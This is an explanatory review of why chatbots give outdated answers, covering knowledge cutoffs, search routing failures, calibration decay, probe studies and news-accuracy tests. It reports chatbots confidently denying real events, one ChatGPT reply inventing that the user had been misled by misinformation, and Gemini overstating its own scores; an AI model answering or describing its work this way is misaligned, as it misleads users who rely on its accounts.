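# Outdated chatbot answers: their effect on user trust and decisions, and ways to reduce the harm

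## What an outdated answer is and how a chatbot comes to give one

An outdated answer is one that used to be correct but that a chatbot presents as correct now. For example, the chatbot may name a minister who has since resigned, or quote a tax threshold from the year before last. Unlike an invented answer, an outdated one was once true, so a user who checks it against an old newspaper or web page may find it confirmed.

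Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini generate text with a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text. During training, the program computes a probability for every word that might come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After trillions of such steps, the parameters contain a good deal of information about the world, because a program cannot reliably complete "The capital of Australia is" unless they encode that the capital is Canberra. This information is not stored as readable entries, so nobody can look up a country's finance minister in the model, check how old the information is and correct it.

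Developers stop adding text to a model's training data at some point, and the date after which the data contain little or nothing is the model's knowledge cutoff. As the world changes after that date, the model's knowledge becomes outdated. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) write in *LLMLagBench* that developers seldom update a finished model because further training of a large one is often impractical, and because feeding it new text bit by bit can damage what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. So people go on using models long after their knowledge cutoffs. Jozefiak compared 20 models in September 2026 in *How Stale Is Your AI?*, a personal website that links each date to a document from the developer. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025, so its knowledge was 13 months old at release and 20 months old by the time of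 the comparison. The gap can be much shorter, as with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026 with a cutoff in May.

Developers can work around the cutoff with retrieval, in which the chatbot's software fetches documents from the web or a database and gives their text to the model along with the user's question. The model then writes its answer from both. Most large chatbots can now do this, but they still give outdated answers. Researchers have measured how often this happens and, much less often, how it affects the people who read the answers. Most experiments with users tested wrong answers of every kind and did not separate out the outdated ones, which would require a definition of "outdated".

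### A definition

Take a question *q* whose correct answer can change, and write *a*(*q*, *t*) for the answer that is correct at time *t*. For "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" the function has the value David Cameron in March 2016 and Theresa May in March 2017. A user asks at time *t* and the chatbot gives the answer *x*. The answer is outdated if

*x* ≠ *a*(*q*, *t*), but *x* = *a*(*q*, *s*) for some earlier time *s* < *t*,

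and if the chatbot presents *x* as holding at *t*. The span of time during which *x* is correct is its validity period, so an outdated answer is one that arrives after its validity period has ended. The condition about presentation matters. "In March 2016 the prime minister was David Cameron" will be true forever, and a chatbot that puts its answer in this form has given an old answer without giving an outdated one.

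A fabricated answer is one that was never correct, meaning that *x* differs from *a*(*q*, *s*) at every time up to the present. For example, a chatbot fabricates an answer when it names a prime minister who never held the office. To distinguish fabricated answers from outdated ones, a tester needs the whole history of correct answers, because a test that compares each answer only with today's value will count both as wrong. An answer can meet the definition of outdated regardless of what caused it. If a model guesses at random and happens to name a former officeholder, its answer is outdated, even though nothing about its training data explains the guess.

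A wrong answer to a question about the past can look like an outdated one. "Who was prime minister in March 2016?" specifies a date, so its correct answer stays the same no matter when someone asks. If a chatbot replies "Theresa May", it has named a prime minister from the wrong period. Newer data would not fix this mistake, because the passage of time did not cause it.

A chatbot's answer can also be correct when given and become outdated later. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that gave the right answer to half of them. One question asked which country has the largest forested area per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment, but it had changed to Guyana by November 29, according to a footnote to the published list of questions. An answer of "Suriname"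 that was correct at time *t* was therefore false for anyone who read it later. The same can happen to any chatbot answer that someone pastes into a report or leaves in a saved conversation. A better model cannot prevent this, though a date on the answer would warn the reader. The correct answer *a*(*q*, *t*) can also depend on record-keeping. The footnote relies on a website's ranking, and forests and populations change little in a few months, so the change probably came from the published figures.

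### How fast answers expire

Some facts outlast any cutoff and others are doubtful within weeks. A simple model makes the difference concrete. Suppose that facts of a certain kind change *r* times a year on average, and that a change is equally likely at any moment, whatever happened before. The number of changes in *t* years then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *rt*, the probability of no change at all is exp(−*rt*), and so

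P(changed) = 1 − exp(−*rt*).

If a fact changes *r* times a year on average, the probability that it has changed *t* years after a model's training cutoff is 1 − exp(−*rt*). For an office that people hold for four years on average, *r* = 0.25. Eighteen months after the cutoff, *t* = 1.5, so the probability that someone new holds the office is 1 − exp(−0.375), or about 31%. It reaches 50% after 2.8 years. If a country moves its capital once in 200 years on average, the probability that the capital has changed after the same eighteen months is 0.7%.

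An answer that contains many facts goes out of date sooner than any one of them is likely to, because the rates at which the facts change add up. For a list of ten ministers who each serve four years on average and leave independently of one another, *rt* is 3.75 after eighteen months, and the probability that at least one name is out of date is 98%. Real ministers tend to leave together after an election, which lowers that probability, but the list is still much more likely to be out of date than a single name.

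The formula assumes a constant rate of change, which is plainly false for many single facts. American presidential terms end on a fixed day in January, so the chance of a change is tiny for years and then jumps, and tax rates tend to change with the fiscal year. The formula is better suited to averages, such as the share of the world's ministers whom a model would now name wrongly. It also ignores the rare fact that changes and then changes back. A more practical difficulty is that *t* has to be known. If a model's knowledge of the office in the example really ended a year before its stated cutoff, *t* is 2.5 and the probability rises from 31% to 46%. Stated cutoffs are quite often wrong by such amounts.

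### Answers from memory: declared and effective cutoffs

A chatbot can most directly give an outdated answer when its model answers from its parameters alone. The age of the answer then depends on when the model's knowledge ends. The usual guide to this is the declared cutoff, the date the developer announces. Many developers don't announce one, and Jozefiak found a published date for only 10 of the 20 models compared.

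Where a date exists, its meaning can vary. Anthropic has published several dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model from October 2025. *Models overview*, a page for software developers, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff" of July 2025, when the training data end. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for ordinary users, gives only the July date. *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026), which reproduces the instructions given to the model, puts the reliable cutoff at the end of January 2025. These dates are largely consistent, apart from the small difference between January and February, but a user who relies on the help page will think the model's knowledge is reliable up to a date about half a year later than the developer pages suggest.

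A declared date can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns researchers who test whether models can predict events not to trust declared dates, because a model may have already read about the outcome. A developer may mean only the main body of training text, but models are also trained on records of users' preferences, which are collected later and carry traces of newer events. Actual knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date. The release date is the only firm upper limit, and even that fails if the developer later adds new facts to the model's instructions.

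A model's knowledge of a subject can also end before its declared cutoff, which is the more serious error for a user worried about outdated answers. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model actually knows a subject well. In its opening example, a person asks for tax advice from a model with a declared cutoff in 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

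They used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text. They collected monthly versions of Wikipedia's 5,000 most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's average perplexity for each month. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month with the lowest average, because the model most closely matches that month's versions. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest for the versions from mid-2019.

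Cheng and colleagues examined these models' open training data and found two causes. First, developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web released in dated editions, and a 2023 edition contains Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016 because other sites copy pages and keep the old copies online. Second, the software that developers use to remove duplicates misses near-copies that differ only in spacing or footnote numbers. Old versions therefore enter the training data many times, while the fresh official copy usually enters once. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were older than 2023. A comparison with another family of models supports this explanation. The Pile, another collection of training data, included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and models trained on it sharply match Wikipedia as of that month. When developers trained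 the same kind of model on a version of the Pile without the repeats, the sharp match disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

These models were small by present standards, and the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it has an overlooked result. The effective cutoffs for *New York Times* articles, which are rarely rewritten, matched the dates of the training data. The cutoffs lagged for pages that people revise, where old and new versions of the same statement both appear in the data. Officeholders, legal limits and prices are listed on pages of this kind.

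The largest comparison of declared and actual cutoffs is LLMLagBench, a test built by Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz. It needs no access to a model's internal probabilities, so it also works on the models behind commercial chatbots. The group sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and manually selected the 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event, or about seven for each week of the period. One question asks for the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. They told each model to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" if it did not know, and a second language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81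 and 0.83).

With the scores in order of date, the group used changepoint detection to find where they drop. This method cuts a series into segments so that the scores within each segment lie close to a common level. Every additional cut reduces the misfit a little, so the method adds a penalty for each cut and keeps only those that reduce the misfit by more than the penalty. The researchers therefore didn't need to set the number of cuts in advance. They then compared the results with the developers' dates and with the cutoff date each model gave when asked.

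| Model | Declared cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Aug 2024 | Aug 2024 | Jan 2023, Mar 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Apr 2025 | Feb 2023, Jan 2025 |
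| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |

For these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, the gap in the table between the declared date and the last drop ranges from zero to ten months. The models' own answers are less accurate. Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, two years before its knowledge dropped off. OpenAI declared that same cutoff for GPT-3.5, so the model may be reproducing text by or about an older chatbot. Users cannot get usable information by asking a chatbot how recent its knowledge is.

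Some of the detected drops may not show when a developer stopped collecting text. At least eleven models from nine developers have their first drop within the same eight days of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting text in the same week. A change in the questions at that point, or in what the public web holds from then on, would better explain the coincidence. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic trained the model first on data up to early 2023 and then on a thinner selection. The final drops vary from model to model and are more trustworthy estimates.

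LLMLagBench also measures something narrower than outdated answers, because its questions concern single events. The date of an actor's death, for example, has no earlier correct value, so a model that answers such a question wrongly has usually made the answer up. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions after its drop, compared with 95% for Claude Sonnet 4, so it had much more opportunity to fabricate. Some answers are outdated, though. Asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model may reply that he is still alive as of 2025, and Pęzik and colleagues admit that their automatic grader might give this a high score. And if Cheng and colleagues were right that the lag is worst for pages that people keep revising, a test built on news events will tend to make models look more current than they are about laws or officeholders.

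Developers can manually supply some of the information a model lacks. A model has no clock, so the chatbot's software usually begins each conversation with a system prompt, a hidden text that gives the date and instructions. Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic is the only major developer that publishes its system prompts. The prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 has a slot for the current date and states the model's training cutoff. It tells the model to give the latest information it has on current affairs, to add that things may have changed, and neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after the cutoff. It also includes specific facts, including a notice that American export controls had interrupted access to two of Anthropic's newer models in June 2026, long after Haiku's training ended.

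The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 likewise stated that Donald Trump was the current president. Willison explains that without this line the model would deny it, partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has a later cutoff. Oddly, the company's help page dates the training data of Opus 4.6 to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Either the line was left over from earlier models, or seven months of new text had not been enough to outweigh years of old text. Such patches reach only some users. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published versions serve some chats in which web search is off and do not apply to the interface through which other companies build products on the same models.

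### Searches that never start and searches that find old pages

Retrieval lets a chatbot find information on the web from after its cutoff, but chatbots do not search for every question. A search takes computing power and makes the user wait, so chatbots use an automatic router, which estimates from a question's wording and context whether the model's memory is enough. If the router wrongly skips a search, the user gets an answer from memory even though the service advertises live search.

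This seems to be what happened in January 2026. On January 3 American forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", denied both the invasion and the capture, and blamed the confusion on things like sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search service that promises real-time web content, rejected the premise of the question and described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". It added that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus, who retells the test in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

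Under the definition above, ChatGPT's reply contains two errors. The statement "Maduro has not been captured" was outdated, since it had been true until that day. The explanation of how the user had become confused was fabricated, since the user was not confused. Perplexity's reply included an accurate clause with a date, but the denial around it was inaccurate.

*Wired* treated the denials as expected behavior for models with a cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT in the test. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, also told Barrett that a model by itself is stuck in the time of its training. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. When its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. They argue in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that OpenAI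 is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault must lie in inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's explanation also suggests a fault in how the system handled the question. A spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing to answer it.

The Tow Center's evidence is thin on its own, because it repeated one question once, when the web held far more about the raid than it had in the first hours. Marcus had already got better results a couple of hours after Barrett and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem, which nobody outside the company can check. Still, the diagnosis fits the facts better than the cutoff does, since Claude and Google's chatbot also run on models with cutoffs and answered correctly on the same day. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT's training data was out of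 date, but the router is more likely the reason ChatGPT relied on that data. Companies do not disclose how their routers work, so users cannot tell in advance which questions will trigger a search. CJR therefore calls the failure a product defect, which raises the question of who is responsible for such failures.

Unlike a question about a military raid, many questions whose answers change over time don't look like questions about the news. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with a declared cutoff of December 2023, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in manufacturing workers calls for intervention. The question appears to be about toxicology, but the answer depends on regulations, and the European Union adopted 15 micrograms as its limit for workers in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. The model cited American workplace standards, which Pęzik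 and colleagues describe as outdated, and gave guidance based on higher, less protective thresholds without warning that its information might be old. Because the new limit is European and the thresholds in the answer were American, the model may have used standards from the wrong place as well as the wrong time. The question also contains no words like "today" or "latest", so a router that relies on such cues would not trigger a search.

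A search can also return an old page. The stale copies that Cheng and colleagues found in Common Crawl are on ordinary sites, where a search engine may find them too. The chatbot then returns *a*(*q*, *s*), where *s* depends on the age of the page instead of the model's cutoff. If the page is older than the cutoff, the search makes matters worse, and old documents can override a correct answer that the model would have given from memory. The formula still applies, with *t* counted from the date of the page. For the office that people hold for four years on average, if the page is five years old, the probability that someone else holds the office now is 71%.

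## Why an outdated answer sounds as certain as a current one

A person who last followed British politics in 2016 would probably hesitate before naming today's prime minister, but a chatbot with equally old information usually names one in the same tone it uses to name the capital of Australia. This is partly because "confidence" can mean three different things in a chatbot, and most users see only one of them.

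### Three things called confidence

A researcher with access to a model's next-word probabilities can calculate the answer probability, which is how probable the model made its answer. A related measure, entropy, is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread across many words. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "very high". The model produces this text word by word like any other, so it may not match the answer probability. Expressed confidence is how sure the answer sounds to its reader.

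A chatbot can sound certain even when the model gives its answer only a moderate probability. Suppose a model gives 60% to "Theresa May" and 40% to "David Cameron". The software picks one name and may write "The prime minister is Theresa May", the same sentence it would write if the probability were 99%. The model adds a word like "probably" only if it has learned to do so in such cases.

The answer probability itself estimates which words would come next in text like the training data, so it is high when that text is consistent, even if the answer is no longer correct. Text from 2015 overwhelmingly named David Cameron as prime minister, and a model trained only on such text would still give his name a high probability long after he left office. Familiarity may add to the problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a finding by Lindsey and colleagues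 that a model's mechanism for recognizing whether it knows a person or thing appears to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. If so, a model could recognize a well-known country or company even when the fact it retrieves is years old.

A model's stated confidence can also be far from its actual performance. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University in which people and chatbots estimated their own scores before and after several tasks. People who had done worse than expected lowered their estimates afterwards, but the chatbots did not. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14. None of these errors involved outdated facts.

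### How calibration decays

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Researchers often measure miscalibration by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. This average is called the expected calibration error, and it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

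The size of the error depends on how confidence is measured. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on multiple-choice exam questions. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the error was 0.11 when they used answer probabilities, but 0.41 when they asked the model to give each option a percentage.

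A model can be well calibrated at its cutoff and lose that calibration as the world changes. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, and 900 of them are right at the cutoff. If the facts change at a continuous rate of 15% a year, a share exp(−0.15 × 2), or 74%, of the right answers are still right after two years, which leaves about 667. After four years, about 494 are right, fewer than half of the original 1,000. The model hasn't changed and still gives each answer with 90% confidence, so its calibration error has grown from 0 to 0.23 after two years and 0.41 after four. To stay calibrated, it would have to multiply its confidence by exp(−*rt*), where *r* is the rate of change and *t* is the number of years since the cutoff. This requires today's date and a rough estimate of how fast each kind of fact changes.

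*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) called this problem "poor temporal calibration", and *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) measured it directly. The second study used 322 questions that people had typed into a search engine. Between 2018 and 2021, 157 of the answers changed, or about 22% a year, though the questions came from a set chosen because their answers depend on time. Two systems built on 2018 data answered them, one from memory and one using an old copy of Wikipedia. A separate program estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

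| | Marked against 2018 answers | Marked against 2021 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from memory | 36% | 17% |
| Accuracy, with old Wikipedia | 38% | 17% |
| Calibration error, from memory | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Calibration error, with old Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Withholding less confident answers, a common safeguard, fails in the same way. Zhang and Choi set each system's confidence threshold so that 55% of the answers above it were right in 2018. By 2021, only 27% and 22% of the answers above the same threshold were right for the two systems. When they set the confidence to zero for every answer that had changed, the calibration errors fell to 0.12 and 0.17, so the changed answers account for the whole decline. These systems are obsolete, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that stays fixed while the facts change.

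### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Forgetting* that models carry a signal for facts that have changed, but that this signal is separate from uncertainty. They argue that any method based on uncertainty, including a warning system that looks for small rises in it, is therefore "by construction" unable to detect outdated facts.

In one study, six open models answered 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies. The models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026, as in "Who coaches PSG in 2026?" The public database Wikidata provided the full list of holders for every position, with dates, so outdated answers could be distinguished from fabricated ones.

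As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Elbadry and colleagues adjusted the weights until the sum was high for facts that had changed since the model's cutoff and low for the others, then tested the probe on facts it had not seen. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

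At first the probes scored 0.94 or more on every model, partly because they could detect the year in the question. A fact can only have changed after the cutoff if the question is about a later year. When the researchers kept only questions about years after the cutoff, the scores fell to between 0.83 and 0.95. Eleven other methods, which relied on entropy, agreement between repeated answers, or probes trained for truth or uncertainty, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

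Elbadry and colleagues then gave identical questions to two models with different cutoffs, asking about positions whose holders had changed between the two dates. In twelve pairings, the probe gave the older model the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time. Because the questions were the same, they conclude that the probe detects the model's own state of knowledge. They also report that using the signal to decide when to search the web gives comparable accuracy with fewer searches, but they give no figures, so the probe's most practical use remains undemonstrated.

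### Are uncertainty methods blind?

The paper's data contradict the strong claim that a model's uncertainty carries no information about whether an answer is outdated. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for fabricated ones, so the models were on average less certain of outdated answers than of correct ones. They were more confident in about 31% of the outdated answers than in the median correct answer, compared with about 50% if uncertainty were uninformative. Flagging answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the outdated ones, which is poor but better than the roughly 80% that an uninformative signal would miss.

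Uncertainty differed between correct and outdated answers but still scored near chance, probably because the AUROC test measured how well it separated changed facts from unchanged ones, whatever the model had answered. The small models got most questions wrong even when the fact had not changed, and only about 12% of responses across all six models were correct answers about unchanged facts. Uncertainty was therefore high for both changed and unchanged facts. A user would want to separate outdated answers from correct ones, which is a different and apparently easier task.

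The geometric argument is also weaker than it seems, because one signal can evidently help predict another even when their probes' weights are nearly at right angles. Elbadry and colleagues show that the probe's weights are nearly at right angles to those of the probes for correctness and uncertainty. But the correctness and uncertainty probes are also nearly at right angles to each other, and their scores still correlate at −0.13 to −0.40.

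*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' uncertainty is only weakly related to whether an answer can change. It tested eleven models on 400 questions, half with permanent answers and half with answers that change, and found correlations of 0.17 to 0.35. Whether an answer can change is easier to learn than whether it has changed.

### What the probe can be reading

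A model has no information about events that happened after its training. If two football clubs have equally famous coaches and the same press coverage up to the cutoff, and only one coach leaves a month later, nothing in the model can distinguish the two cases, so no method that reads only the model can either. This limit applies to the probe as much as to entropy, so the probe must be using things that were already predictable at the cutoff.

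One possible clue that an answer is outdated is the kind of fact it states. Coaches lose their jobs more often than companies change owners, and models represent such differences internally. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to separate changeable facts from permanent ones and tested them on kinds of facts the probes had not seen. When both changeable and permanent facts could have several answers, the probes were right 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a classifier that saw only the wording of the sentences. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small separate program to classify questions as permanent or changeable from their text, without looking inside the model that answers them. It reached an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 0.91 out of 1.

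The probe may also be responding to the year in the question, even after the correction. For a model with a cutoff in September 2022 and an office that people hold for four years on average, the probability of a change is about 36% by mid-2024 and 61% by mid-2026. A probe that gave later years higher scores would therefore do better than chance. The results are consistent with this. The probe scored 0.93 to 0.95 on the three models with cutoffs in 2022 and 2023, where there were several later years to tell apart, and 0.83 to 0.85 on the three with cutoffs in June 2024. However, there were also fewer changed facts to learn from on those last three models, which could also explain the lower results.

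The comparison of models with different cutoffs does not rule this out. The questions were identical, but each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. If each probe had learned only to react to years well past its model's cutoff, a question about 2024 would score high on a model with a 2022 cutoff and low on one with a mid-2024 cutoff. The newer model's training data may also have included reports of the change, which could affect its activations. Testing a detector given only the year and the type of position would show how much of the result depends on the model's internals.

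Some changes also leave traces before they happen, such as a scheduled election or an announced retirement. The outdated answers in the entropy figures above, however, all name someone who had left before the model's cutoff. Llama 2, for example, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of PSG, although its training data could already have included a successor. Conflicting text about Tuchel and later coaches could have raised the model's entropy. Elbadry and colleagues put answers like "Tom Wolf" for the governor of Pennsylvania, who was in office at the cutoff and left later, in a separate category. Wolf had no successor yet whose coverage could conflict with his, so such answers may well be more confident than the averages suggest.

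Elbadry and colleagues' interventions support the idea of competition between possible holders. When they strengthened a related direction in the activations, probability shifted between past and current holders even where the original answer was correct. They conclude that this direction reflects that competition and is not specific to outdated facts. Removing it from Llama 2 changed none of 300 answers.

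A later study found no usable signal in a similar setting. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 changes of officeholder and tested four open models without chat training. They looked for cases where a model prefers the old name although it can produce the new one when the question includes a date. Such cases made up 4% to 10% of the changes for which the model could recover the new name. Adding a date made the model give the new name in 61% to 81% of these cases, so it had learned the newer fact but still gave the older one more probability. A linear probe for these cases scored only 0.47 to 0.66 on people and organizations absent from its training data.

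This does not directly refute the earlier study, because the target was narrower and rarer than "the fact has changed". But the questions the probe read contained no year, which should matter if the earlier result depended heavily on the year. On present evidence, the probe of Elbadry and colleagues is best understood as predicting which facts are likely to have changed. These predictions could still help decide when to search.

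### Do the results hold for current models?

The models in both probe studies are far smaller and older than those behind today's main chatbots, and outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude, GPT or Gemini because the companies don't release the activations. The logical limit holds at any size, but the numbers may differ for larger models. When the six small models in the study by Elbadry and colleagues gave wrong answers about changed facts, 72% of those answers matched no recorded holder. A larger model has learned more names, so presumably more of its wrong answers would be outdated rather than fabricated, and entropy is worse at catching outdated answers.

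Research on newer models mostly concerns stated confidence and predictions of events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models' probability forecasts for events before and after each model's cutoff. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models averaged 0.11 on events before their cutoffs, even though they were supposed to act as if they did not know the outcomes. On later events they averaged 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The score jumped at each model's own cutoff, September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, while human forecasters found both sets of questions about equally hard.

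Models' confidence levels can also be much too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gave five leading models 300 prediction-market questions that were settled after the models' cutoffs. Answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong 27% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 general questions and found that larger models were usually better calibrated, but newer ones were not always, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. These studies did not test facts that had been true and then changed, so they show overconfidence past the cutoff but do not measure it for outdated answers.

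Models differ widely in how readily they express uncertainty. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, asked 14 models 3,000 questions about invented names, obscure facts, events after the training cutoff and details missing from a supplied document. They combined caution and calibration into a score from 0 to 1, and the models' scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Nearly all the models did very well, however, when a supplied document contained the answer. An assured tone is therefore not inevitable, and much of the difference between models probably comes from training.

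### Training that rewards a confident guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on a hard exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability *p* therefore earns *p* points on average, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer lost *k* points, guessing would raise the average score only when *p* was greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 75% for *k* = 3.

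After the first stage of training, developers often also adjust a model using a reward model, a second program that predicts how people would rate an answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

In all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, this later training improved accuracy but worsened calibration, which is consistent with the argument. The calibration error rose by 13 percentage points on average, and by nearly 3 more when the researchers put the questions in the chat format that users see. The models also gave higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's, by 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked.

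Fierro and colleagues' older results show how chat training can raise a model's confidence about facts that change. Before chat training, Llama 2 gave the first word of its answer an average probability of 0.55 for permanent facts with a single answer and 0.28 for changeable ones. In the chat version, these averages were 0.88 and 0.79, although its answers about changeable facts were much less accurate. Training had shrunk the gap, which could have served as a warning, from 0.27 to 0.09. Two other models in the study kept a larger gap after similar training, so chat training does not always have this effect.

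The incentive to guess explains fabricated answers better than outdated ones. A model that names the officeholder from its training data is usually not guessing. If the answer key is about as old as the data, the name earns full marks, and adding "but this may have changed" earns nothing extra. Penalizing wrong answers would not be enough to change this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a model should answer when its confidence is above 75%, so a model that assigns 97% probability to the old name should still give it. But if people hold the office for four years on average and the cutoff was three years ago, the chance that the name is still right is only about 46%, and the model should respond "I don't know" under the same scoring rule.

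## How often answers are out of date: news, elections and medicine

Researchers have tested chatbots on news, elections and medicine, where correct answers often change, but most counted outdated answers together with other mistakes. Only two of the main studies give a separate figure for outdated answers. The figure was 6% for American voters' questions and 32% to 41% for medical questions. This gap comes mostly from how the researchers chose the questions.

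### News

The largest test on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from searches by the broadcasters' audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible, and those that normally block chatbots from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers against the facts on the day of the answer. They counted an accuracy issue as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

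The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, for example when a link did not support the claim beside it. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, ranging from 18% to 22% across the four chatbots. The 20% figure includes misquotations; without them, the EBU's published totals give 464 answers, or 17%.

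The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common accuracy problems but gives no figure for it. Its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), includes "hallucinated details and outdated information" in the same 20%. The 17% is therefore a rough upper limit for seriously outdated answers, and the true share could be far lower.

Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. At the end of that month, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT's answers to Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, named Olaf Scholz as chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO. Friedrich Merz had replaced Scholz only a month earlier, according to DW's *News Integrity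 in AI Assistants*, but Stoltenberg had been out of office for about eight months. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the country's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 elections instead of those held in May 2025.

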